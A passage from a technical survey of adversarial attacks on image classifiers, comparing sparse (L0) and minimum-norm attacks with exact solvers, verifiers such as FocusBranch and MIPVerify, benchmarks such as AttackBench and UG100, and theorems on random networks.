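over all features, where σ is 0.001. A feature contributes almost 1 if its change is large, and 0 if it hasn't changed. Here is the calculation for the perturbation (0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0), which changes three features.

| Change | Contribution to the smooth count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth count is 1.996. With σ at one millionth it would be 2.99, much closer to the true count of 3, but the slope at 0.1 would fall from 1.65 to 0.002. A larger σ gives a less accurate count but a more useful slope. An L1 penalty pushes every change towards zero equally hard, whereas the smooth count in this example pushes the 0.01 change about a thousand times as hard as the 0.5 change.

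The attack minimises a loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of features. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the label is unchanged. Once the label changes, the loss is zero and only the count has a gradient. Cinà and colleagues therefore need no constant c to balance the two terms.

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move δ against this gradient by the step size, which starts at 1, and clip to the pixel range.
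3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce the step size according to a fixed schedule.
5. Raise τ by 0.01 times the step size if the label has changed, and lower it by the same amount otherwise.

The attack returns the successful perturbation that changes the fewest features. With τ at 0.3, the perturbation in the table becomes (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which changes one feature. If this perturbation still changes the label, τ rises to about 0.31, and otherwise it falls to about 0.29.

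Early in the attack, a single step is large enough to move a new feature past the threshold τ, which avoids the problem PGD₀ has. But an unchanged feature moves by at most the step size, so once the step size is below τ, the attack resets that feature every time. From then on, the attack can refine or shrink the set of changed features but not add to it.

The threshold matters far more than the smooth count. Without it, the median perturbation on one CIFAR-10 network changed 3,070 of the 3,072 values, almost all of them slightly, compared with 32 for the full attack. Cinà and colleagues call every component essential, but keeping the threshold τ fixed at its starting value made little difference on the two networks tested. The median stayed at 32 on the first and rose from 20 to 21 on the other.

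Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero for 1,000 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations, it changed a median of 11, 15 and 32 values, respectively. FMN changed 26, 33 and 52. BB, the attack that follows the boundary, changed 16, 17 and 34 when they gave it misclassified starting images. On an undefended ImageNet network, BB took 232 seconds per image and changed a median of seven values, while σ-zero took 1.2 seconds and changed five. On three defended ImageNet networks, σ-zero's medians ranged from 3 to 23. They also report that σ-zero beat the other L0 attacks in *AttackBench*.

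### Sparse-RS: random search without gradients

Sparse-RS needs only the network's scores. It chooses k pixels at random and sets each of their channels to 0 or 1. It then repeatedly swaps some of the chosen pixels for others with new random colours, and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels at once as the run progresses.

Every candidate is within the budget, so the attack needs no projection, and zero slopes don't hinder it. In the four-pixel example with k = 2, the random starting point solves the problem with probability 1/24, because it picks c and d with probability 1/6 and then sets both to 1 with probability 1/4.

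Croce and colleagues also analysed random search on a linear classifier whose features are all 0 or 1, assuming that it swaps one feature at a time. Their formula gives the expected number of queries, or evaluations of the classifier, needed to fill all k places from among the m most useful of d features:

(d − k) · k · the sum over i from 0 to k − 1 of 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)).

With 3,072 features and k = 24, random search needs about 980 queries to find 24 features among the best 300, fewer than it would take to measure the effect of each feature separately. Finding exactly the best 24 takes about 117,000 queries.

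A good set of pixels was often enough to cause an error. On two undefended ImageNet networks, Sparse-RS changed 50 of the 50,176 pixels and caused errors on 98.2% and 95.8% of images with up to 10,000 queries. PGD₀ caused errors on 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image for one of these networks, and the median attack took 25 queries. Croce and colleagues reported that Sparse-RS beat every gradient-based attack they tried, but these did not include σ-zero or Sparse-PGD, which did not yet exist.

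### When gradients win

Cinà and colleagues compared the newer attacks on CIFAR-10, letting each change at most 24 values per image. The gradient attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, and Sparse-RS, which makes no backward passes, had 2,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, including those the network got wrong before the attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of the two versions.

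| Network trained against | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 77.1 | 66.4 | 72.5 | 38.2 |
| L2 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| L1, first network | 38.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| L1, second network | 55.7 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 34.4 |

The gap between σ-zero and random search was larger on ImageNet, which has many more features to choose from. With a budget of 100 values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images against an undefended network and 78.8% against a defended one, while Sparse-RS reached 89.3% and 45.9%. The *σ-zero* paper names only the second L1-trained network as an exception to its attack's lead, but Sparse-RS was also ahead on an MNIST network in its results, succeeding on 98.9% of images at 24 pixels compared with 98.1% for σ-zero.

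Gradient-based attacks do less well in Zhong and Liu's comparison, which allows changes to 20 whole pixels on CIFAR-10. In their evaluation ensemble, Sparse-RS and each version of Sparse-PGD get 10,000 iterations. The table shows accuracy under attack for one network of each kind, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Network trained against | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, selected pixels | Sparse-PGD, all pixels | Sparse-RS |
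|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 25.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| L2 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| L1 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 |
| L0, using Sparse-PGD examples | 78.0 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

The better version of Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on all six networks trained against L1 or L2, but Sparse-RS won on all four trained against L-infinity and all four trained against L0. The network in the last row, trained on Sparse-PGD examples, classified about 75% of images correctly under Sparse-PGD, but random search fooled it on more than half of those images, which is a sign of gradient masking.

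Gradient-based attacks therefore do better when the image is large, queries are limited and the network wasn't trained against sparse attacks. The two comparisons don't show how σ-zero would perform on a network trained against L0 attacks, because Cinà and colleagues didn't test one.

### FocusBranch: proving that a few pixels are not enough

All these attacks give upper bounds on the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the label. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can prove that no change to a given number of pixels alters the label.

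The verifier first replaces the network's margin with a linear function that is never higher than the true margin. It then finds the lowest value of that function using the greedy rule for linear classifiers, which adds up the largest decreases that the allowed number of pixels can produce. If the lowest value is still positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

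Suppose an image has four pixels, the budget is two, and the linear bound starts at 0.8. Pixels 1 to 4 can lower it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The two largest falls add up to 0.9, which leaves −0.1, so the first attempt is inconclusive. If pixel 3 changes, the largest possible fall is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which leaves 0.1, so all of those cases are safe. If pixel 4 changes, the largest possible fall is 0.6, so those cases are safe too. Of the six possible pairs, only pixels 1 and 2 remain, and the verifier passes that pair to an exact solver.

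FocusBranch can also handle the pixels of a real image in groups, chosen so that every relevant combination of pixels falls inside at least one group. It first samples some cases to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest. It recomputes the linear bounds for each smaller case, which usually makes them tighter.

Deng and colleagues tested 11 networks with 384 to 4,504 neurons on 100 images each, from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They used σ-zero to look for adversarial examples, then tried to verify the images for which they knew of no attack within the budget. Their results for the 11 networks add up to the following counts of correctly classified images.

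| Pixel budget | Attack already known | Proved robust | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

The last column includes images whose verification exceeded the 30-minute limit, and may include some for which the exact solver found an adversarial example. At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 images robust, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier verifier.

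These figures also show how well the attack works. With a budget of three pixels, it missed no vulnerable images, because every image without a known attack was robust. With four pixels, it missed at most 10 of a possible 219 vulnerable images. An image with a known attack at four pixels and a proof of robustness at three has a minimal L0 distance of exactly four.

How a network is trained affects how much the FocusBranch verifier can prove. Deng and colleagues further trained one fully connected MNIST network against L0 perturbations. Among images without a known attack, FocusBranch verified 48% at six pixels on the retrained network, compared with 22% on the original. On one Fashion-MNIST network, it verified only 4 of 47.

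They tested two more networks, but only for changes to three pixels. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images, taking about 13 minutes each on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it verified four of five. A colour pixel has three values, so changing three pixels lets the attacker change nine values. The bounds were loose enough that the verifier relied heavily on the exact solver. The CIFAR-10 networks in the attack comparisons are much larger, and σ-zero typically changed 11 to 32 values on the three described above. It is not known how close those counts are to the minimum.

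## How far attacks fall short on trained networks

To measure an attack's optimality gap, researchers need to know the minimal distance, which an exact solver can find only for fairly small networks. For larger ones, they compare each attack's result with the best result from many attacks.

### Why the minimum is hard to compute

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is linear, so finding the smallest L1 or L-infinity perturbation within that pattern is a linear program, which a computer can usually solve quickly. But a network with 72 ReLUs has up to 2⁷² patterns, about 4.7 × 10²¹, and the nearest adversarial example could be in any of them.

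Every known method guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation needs a huge search in some cases. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given L-infinity distance is NP-complete, and extends the result to other norms, including L1 and L2. A proposed adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computing the minimal distance is at least as hard, because it shows whether an adversarial example exists within any given distance.

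The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. A network can encode such a formula.

1. Each variable is an input feature, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Every feature starts at 0.5, and the L-infinity budget is 0.5, so the attack can set it to anything from 0 to 1.
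2. Each clause contributes the sum of its terms, capped at 1, where "not c" counts as 1 − c. One ReLU is enough to apply the cap.
3. Each variable incurs a penalty equal to its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, times the number of clauses. This also takes one ReLU.
4. The network changes its label if the clause total minus the penalties is more than the number of clauses minus one half.

With two clauses and three variables, the starting input scores 2 − 3 = −1, and any choice of values that satisfies both clauses scores 2, above the cutoff of 1.5. Values between 0 and 1 don't help the attack, because rounding a feature to 0 or 1 lowers the penalties by at least as much as it can lower the score from the clauses. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so an attack that always found one when it existed would solve satisfiability.

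The theorem is about the worst case and uses networks chosen to encode hard formulas. Marro and Lombardi say they did not consider how likely such networks are in practice. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no attack can be both fast and exact on every ReLU network. But the theorem doesn't establish how far attacks fall short of the smallest perturbation on a network trained to recognise digits.

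### A solver and a binary search

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how far attacks fall short of the smallest perturbation using Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard method for linear programs to networks with ReLUs. Given an input, a target class and a distance, Reluplex either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists.

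A binary search turns these answers into a minimal distance, as it does for PGD, but a negative answer from Reluplex proves that no adversarial example exists within the distance tested. The search interval initially runs from zero to the size of the perturbation found by a Carlini and Wagner attack. The search stops when the interval is narrower than 0.001 and returns the upper end. If the attack's perturbation has size 0.042, the search takes six calls to Reluplex.

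Reluplex originally handled only L-infinity. To add L1, Carlini and colleagues wrote each absolute value as |z| = max(2z, 0) − z, which needs one extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. L1 distances are also larger, so the search needs more calls to Reluplex, such as 13 when it starts from a distance of 6.44.

### Ten digits, nine targets each

The network had three hidden layers of 24 neurons each and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues trained a second version on adversarial examples, following Mądry and colleagues. For each of 10 test images, they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 runs per network and norm. The table covers only the runs that the solver finished.

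| Network and norm | Runs solved | Attack's average distance | Average minimal distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack's perturbations were off the minimum size by about 12% under L-infinity, on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. Under L1, they were off by about 6% on the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the six L1 runs on the ordinary network.

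The last column gives the reduction as a percentage of the attack's distance. An optimality gap is a percentage of the minimum distance, so it is slightly larger for the same shortfall. A reduction of 11.6% corresponds to a gap of about 13%, and 6.3% to about 7%. This probably explains the paper's concluding statement that the attack is often within 6.6% to 13% of optimal.

Some results were much worse than the averages. In many runs, the minimal perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, so the attack's was 43% to 67% larger than necessary. In L1, the attack overshot the minimum by the largest percentage on inputs close to the boundary. On the adversarially trained network, the average minimal distance is only about 1% below the attack's average, but the average reduction per run is 6.3%. This is possible only if the large percentage reductions come from runs with small distances.

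The solver mostly finished the runs with nearby adversarial examples, so the solved runs are not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L-infinity distance was 0.042 on the solved runs and 0.063 over all 90. For each unfinished run, Carlini and colleagues used the closest adversarial example that the search had found before it timed out. The average reduction over all 90 runs is then 6.0%, which understates the true reduction because a longer search might have found closer examples.

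The solver finished more runs on the adversarially trained network under both norms, but the cause remained unknown. Carlini and colleagues counted how often each network's ReLUs switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference.

### A gradient that leads away from the minimum

Carlini and colleagues blame the large misses on local minima. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the minimal perturbation and ended at a larger one. When they started descent a small step from the original image towards the minimal adversarial example, it then found that example.

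Taking random steps before descent did not help much. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the minimum (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/28), so a random start barely moves the image towards the minimum.

When the attack did poorly on an image for one target class, it often did poorly for others too. For one image of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the minimal L-infinity perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. The usual remedy for a bad target is to run the attack against all nine targets and keep the smallest perturbation, but this helps less when the attack does poorly on most of them.

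The attack still measured the benefit of adversarial training well. On the 35 L-infinity runs that the solver finished for both networks, the average minimal distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, while the attack's distances rose by a factor of 4.3. The two factors are close because the attack's relative errors were similar on both networks and largely cancel in the ratio. In seven of the 35 runs, however, the minimal distance fell after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%.

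Attacks that work well on such a small network may not work well on a larger one. Gradient-based L1 attacks failed on Tramèr and Boneh's larger MNIST network, whose convolutional filters could apply one threshold to every pixel. The small network had little scope for this defence, because its fully connected layer of 24 neurons could threshold at most 24 of the 784 pixels individually. This may be why the average L1 reduction on the small network was only 6%.

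### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact answers much cheaper. Their verifier, MIPVerify, describes the network with linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y must then satisfy

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a) and y ≤ u·a, with a equal to 0 or 1.

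These constraints force y to equal z when a is 1 and to equal zero when a is 0. The solver can minimise the size of the perturbation under L1, L2 or L-infinity without extra binary variables for the norm. It can also check whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation budget, as Reluplex does.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve but less precise. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, an input of 1 could then give any output from 1 to 1.8, although the real output is 1. If these looser constraints rule out an adversarial example, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver fixes some variables at 0 or 1 and solves each case separately.

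Many ReLUs need no variable. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off, and if l is at least zero, it is always on. The verifier computes rough bounds for every unit and spends more time only on those whose state is still uncertain. It also restricts the input to the perturbation budget from the start, which keeps the bounds tight.

Computing bounds only for images within the perturbation budget made the most difference in Tjeng and colleagues' tests on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and examined about two cases. When it computed bounds for all possible images instead, it took 58 seconds and examined about 650 cases. The verifier found minimal perturbations 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

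For one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within a perturbation budget of 0.1. They found one for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none. They also report that, across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they compared, their verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack. Each extra example is an image on which the attack failed even though an adversarial example existed within the budget. Because the budgets were fixed, the comparison shows how often the attack failed in this way, but not how much larger a perturbation it would have needed.

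### What size of network a solver can handle

Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs in 2017, but the number of units is a poor guide to difficulty because a unit that cannot switch between active and inactive within the perturbation budget adds almost nothing to the search. Few units may be able to switch if the network was trained for provable robustness or the budget is small. Finding a minimal distance is harder than checking a small budget because the solver must rule out every perturbation below that distance, and more units can switch at larger distances.

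In 2026, FocusBranch gave a definite answer for most of the images tried on an MNIST network with nearly 35,000 neurons, but only for changes to three pixels. That same year, Scionis and colleagues still used the best attack results as their reference for the much larger networks in most attack comparisons.

### UG100: thousands of exact distances

Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify to compare attacks with exact L-infinity distances on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They trained three architectures on each dataset, each in three ways: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and adversarial training designed to make the network easier to verify. The 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 weights each.

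For each image and network, they kept the closest adversarial example found by seven methods: the Carlini and Wagner attack, DeepFool, PGD, the fast gradient sign method, BIM (the iterated sign method), BB and random noise. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours, a little over one for each pair of image and network.

| Attack settings | MNIST, average excess | CIFAR-10, average excess |
|---|---|---|
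| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Balanced | 4.65% | 2.04% |

The balanced settings took about eight hours on one desktop-class machine and did about as well as the strong settings, which ran the same attacks with more computation. This is what one would expect if most of the remaining error came from local minima.

These gaps are smaller than the gap of about 13% for the Carlini and Wagner attack alone, possibly because the studies differed in several ways. Marro and Lombardi kept the best of seven results and accepted any wrong label, while Carlini and colleagues tested one attack against fixed targets. The networks also differed, and the CIFAR-10 ones were weak classifiers that labeled only 48% to 56% of images correctly with ordinary training.

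Like the earlier study, this one leaves out the cases that the solver could not settle, which on average made up 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The attacks' gaps on those cases are unknown and may be larger than on the others.

Marro and Lombardi asked whether an attack's distance could stand in for the exact one. An attack whose distance was always 10% too high would serve almost as well as a solver, because one could correct its answers. A straight-line fit from attack distance to exact distance explained 99.2% of the variation on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. This is strong evidence about the overall pattern, but a fit can explain nearly all the variation between easy and hard images and still be far off for a single image. On about 20% of the MNIST images, the attacks' distance was too large by at least 1/255, which is one grey level in an ordinary image file.

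The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. Removing the one-step sign method and random noise hardly changed the fit. With the strong settings on MNIST, a pool of only BIM, BB and the Carlini and Wagner attack still explained 98.8% of the variation.

Marro and Lombardi released the exact and attack-generated adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new L-infinity attack can run it on the same networks and compare its distances with the exact ones without rerunning the solver.

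### AttackBench: the best known perturbation as a reference

Cinà and colleagues compared attacks with one another on networks that a solver cannot handle. Their benchmark, AttackBench, includes 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original authors. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of which had some defence. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the runs it lists, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

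Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined. The benchmark limits passes rather than iterations because some attacks use several passes per iteration. It counts the passes from outside the attack and, after the limit, returns correct predictions and zero gradients so that the attack can't make further progress. It also records the best adversarial example the attack found, even if the attack would have returned a later, worse one.

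The score uses the curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Let A be the accuracy on unmodified images, and let ε₀ be the budget at which the best known perturbations bring accuracy to zero. The score is

(A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the best known curve),

with both areas taken from 0 to ε₀.

A few very robust images can make an attack look nearly optimal, so a score of 98% does not mean that perturbations are 2% too large. Suppose the best known distances for four images are 1, 3, 5 and 9, and an attack finds 1, 6, 7 and 12. Then ε₀ is 9, the two areas are 4.5 and 5.75, and the attack scores 3.25/4.5, or 72%. Adding a fifth image on which both distances are 90 raises ε₀ to 90 and the score to 98%, although the attack is just as far off on the first four images. Cinà and colleagues intend the score to be more lenient on robust networks, because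 those networks are harder to fool.

The table gives the leading attack under each norm and its average score across the networks. APGDₜ is APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | Score | ImageNet leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | DDN | at least 98.1% |
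| L-infinity | APGDₜ | 97.6% | APGDₜ | 99.2% |

No attack reached 100%, so every attack missed a perturbation that another one found. The choice of attack matters most under L0, where FMN, the runner-up on CIFAR-10, scored only 85.3%. Under L2, the top five on CIFAR-10 were within about two percentage points of each other.

Scores vary widely between networks, which the averages don't show. DDN scored between 96% and 98% on three CIFAR-10 networks, 89% on one with a certified defence, and 83% on one whose defence obscures the gradients. On that last network, an L-infinity implementation of FAB changed the label on 99.9% of the images but scored only 0.6%, because its perturbations were very large. It scored 98.4% on another network.

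Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the one-step sign method scored only 62.9%, even with a separate search for the best step size on each image. An implementation of the Carlini and Wagner attack did no better, at 62.5%. The pass limit probably lowered its score, since the attack normally runs for far longer. PDPGD led under L1 but scored only 39.3% under L0 on CIFAR-10, which does not support the PDPGD paper's claim that it beat the leading attacks under all four norms.

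Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks. The original L1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while a version in another library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to a setting that restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L-infinity, two versions of APGD scored 97.0% and 39.1%, and the lower-scoring one used cross-entropy instead of a loss based on the logits. Researchers who use a poor implementation could easily mistake the attack's failure for robustness in the model.

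All the top attacks vary their step size, and nearly all rescale or project the gradient so that its raw length doesn't set the size of the step. But the attacks differ in many other ways, and Cinà and colleagues did not change one feature at a time to test its effect.

The reference in every score is still not a proved minimum. All the attacks in the benchmark rely on gradients, so they may all miss the same smaller perturbation, which would make the reference too large. Such overestimates do occur on small networks, where even the best of seven methods overestimated the minimum by 2% to 5% on average.

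### What ensembles of minimum-norm attacks add

Different attacks miss different perturbations, so keeping the smallest result for each image improves on any single attack. If one attack finds distances of 4 and 7 on two images and another finds 6 and 5, keeping the smaller distance for each image gives 4 and 5. Scionis and colleagues ask how to get the most from such an ensemble with a limited number of passes.

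Scionis and colleagues' pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGDmin, their own version of APGD. Most of the attacks can restart from random points, and all can target specific classes. The researchers build the ensemble greedily, starting with no attacks. At each step, they compare every permitted way of giving an attack more passes and pick the one that raises the average score most per added pass. They chose the allocation on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network.

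The best single attack need not belong in the best ensemble. DDN had led the L2 ranking in AttackBench and was in the L2 pool, but the greedy rule gave it no passes. The L2 ensemble combined PDGD (a relative of PDPGD), APGDmin and ALMA, another penalty-based attack. The L0 ensemble depended mainly on σ-zero, which received 3,200 of the 4,000 passes, including its restarts.

The next table gives average scores on the 13 test networks. The reference is now the best result from the whole pool of attacks, including their restarts and targeted runs. The comparison is with AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks that tests one budget at a time.

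| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 passes | Ensemble, 12,000 passes | Networks on which the larger ensemble scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | – | 97.1% | 99.3% | – |
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The comparison favours the ensembles somewhat, because their members come from the pool that defines the reference and were chosen greedily to maximise this score. AutoAttack doesn't return a minimal distance, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at 10 budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines.

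The ensembles had a smaller advantage when the test used a single standard budget. With 12,000 passes, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks under L2, 10 under L1 and five under L-infinity. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network under L2, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 passes per image for one budget, while a single ensemble run covers every budget.

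The full curve matters because the ranking of defences depends on the budget. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places as the budget varied. The ranking depends even more on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first over the whole L-infinity curve ranked 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to reject weak defences early. More passes can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one without further tests. The full 12,000-pass ensemble would also rank the new network lower, but this doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

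The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot faithfully test defences that mask their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which searches at random. At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack reduced accuracy slightly further than the 12,000-pass ensemble did on eight of the 13 test networks. On each of those eight, it fooled the network on at least one image for which the ensemble had found no adversarial example within the budget, so the ensemble's distance for that image was not the smallest possible.

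## Random networks, where a gradient step provably succeeds

Several theorems guarantee that a single short gradient step changes the label when a network's weights are random, although attacks on trained networks have no such guarantee.

In these theorems, the input x has d features and an L2 norm of about √d, so a typical feature is about 1 in size. The network outputs one number, whose sign is the label. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution, scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. The network is untrained and there are no correct labels, so an adversarial example is a nearby input that flips the sign of the output.

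A random linear classifier gives a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the input x has norm √d and each weight has variance 1/d. The weight vector w then has a length of about 1, and the score w·x is typically about 1 in size, so the distance to the boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, is also about 1. With 3,072 features, √d is about 55, so a perturbation of about 2% of the input's norm is enough to reach the boundary.

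### Three conditions on the output and its gradient

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that many random convolutional networks are about as easy to fool. (A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image.) Their proof uses two constants, a and C, and three conditions that hold together with high probability:

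1. The output at x is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

Suppose the output starts positive. By conditions 2 and 3, the gradient is at least 2C/3 long everywhere in the ball, so a path that follows it downhill lowers the output by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance. Over a distance of 2a/C, the output falls by at least 4a/3. Since it started no higher than a, it is now negative.

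For example, with a = 1 and C = 0.5, the gradient changes by at most 1/6 within a distance of 4. Its length stays at least 1/3, so a path of length 4 lowers the output by at least 4/3.

A single straight step works too. Let g be the length of the gradient at x. Along the straight line, the slope weakens by at most C/3 ≤ g/3, so it stays at least 2g/3. A step of length 2a/g therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, to −a/3 or below.

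### Why the conditions hold

The output is small because random contributions mostly cancel. Suppose the last layer multiplies 10,000 signals of size 1 by random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. If all the products had the same sign, they would add up to about 80, but with random signs the total is typically about 1. Daniely and Mehalel can take a = 10 when the slope of the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) never exceeds 1. The output then exceeds 10 for at most 1% of weight draws.

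The gradient's length depends on squared slopes, which cannot cancel. The gradient could still vanish if most units in some layer had slopes near zero. Daniely and Mehalel rule this out by assuming that, for every value r, the activation function has a useful slope at r or at −r. A random unit is equally likely to receive either value, so each layer has many units that pass the gradient on, and the proof needs only a tenth of the units in each layer to do so.

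The third condition holds because the gradient changes only when the slopes of the activation functions change. A short move changes those slopes by a limited total amount, and each unit has little influence on the output of a large network. The product of that total and each unit's influence shrinks as the number of positions in the image grows.

This last argument requires that no layer stretch a vector by more than a constant factor. That is hard to show for convolutions because the same few random weights repeat throughout a very large matrix. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies, which a convolution treats separately. With 1,024 positions and 100 channels (values per position), the matrix has 102,400 columns, but it splits into blocks with at most 200 columns each. Standard results on random matrices then bound the stretching in every block.

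### From many small steps to one

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each vanishingly narrow compared with the one before. In these networks, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) changes the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that the gradient stays large near x, but not that it keeps its direction, so the result covers an attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes but not one that takes a single long step.

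Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step is enough for random networks with one hidden layer, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. For smooth activation functions, a move of length 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the network is nearly linear over distances much shorter than √d.

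ReLUs are harder to handle because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but few units switch. With 3,072 features, a move of length 1 turns the input by at most about one degree, which switches at most about 0.6% of random ReLUs on average. This average holds for a direction fixed in advance, but an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover all directions at once.

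Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU networks, the attack doesn't need the gradient at x. The sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of that unit's output weight, gives a single direction that works for most inputs. The attacker only has to choose whether to move forwards or backwards along it.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. The proof divides the network into segments that begin at its narrowest layers, where the images of nearby inputs occupy the fewest dimensions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) allowed more general activation functions and, according to Daniely and Mehalel, removed the restrictions on width. The table gives the theorem for one hidden layer,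 the first case in the paper.

| Result | Network | Activation function | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed depth | ReLU | each layer vanishingly narrow compared with the last | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | smooth | less than exponential in d | one step |
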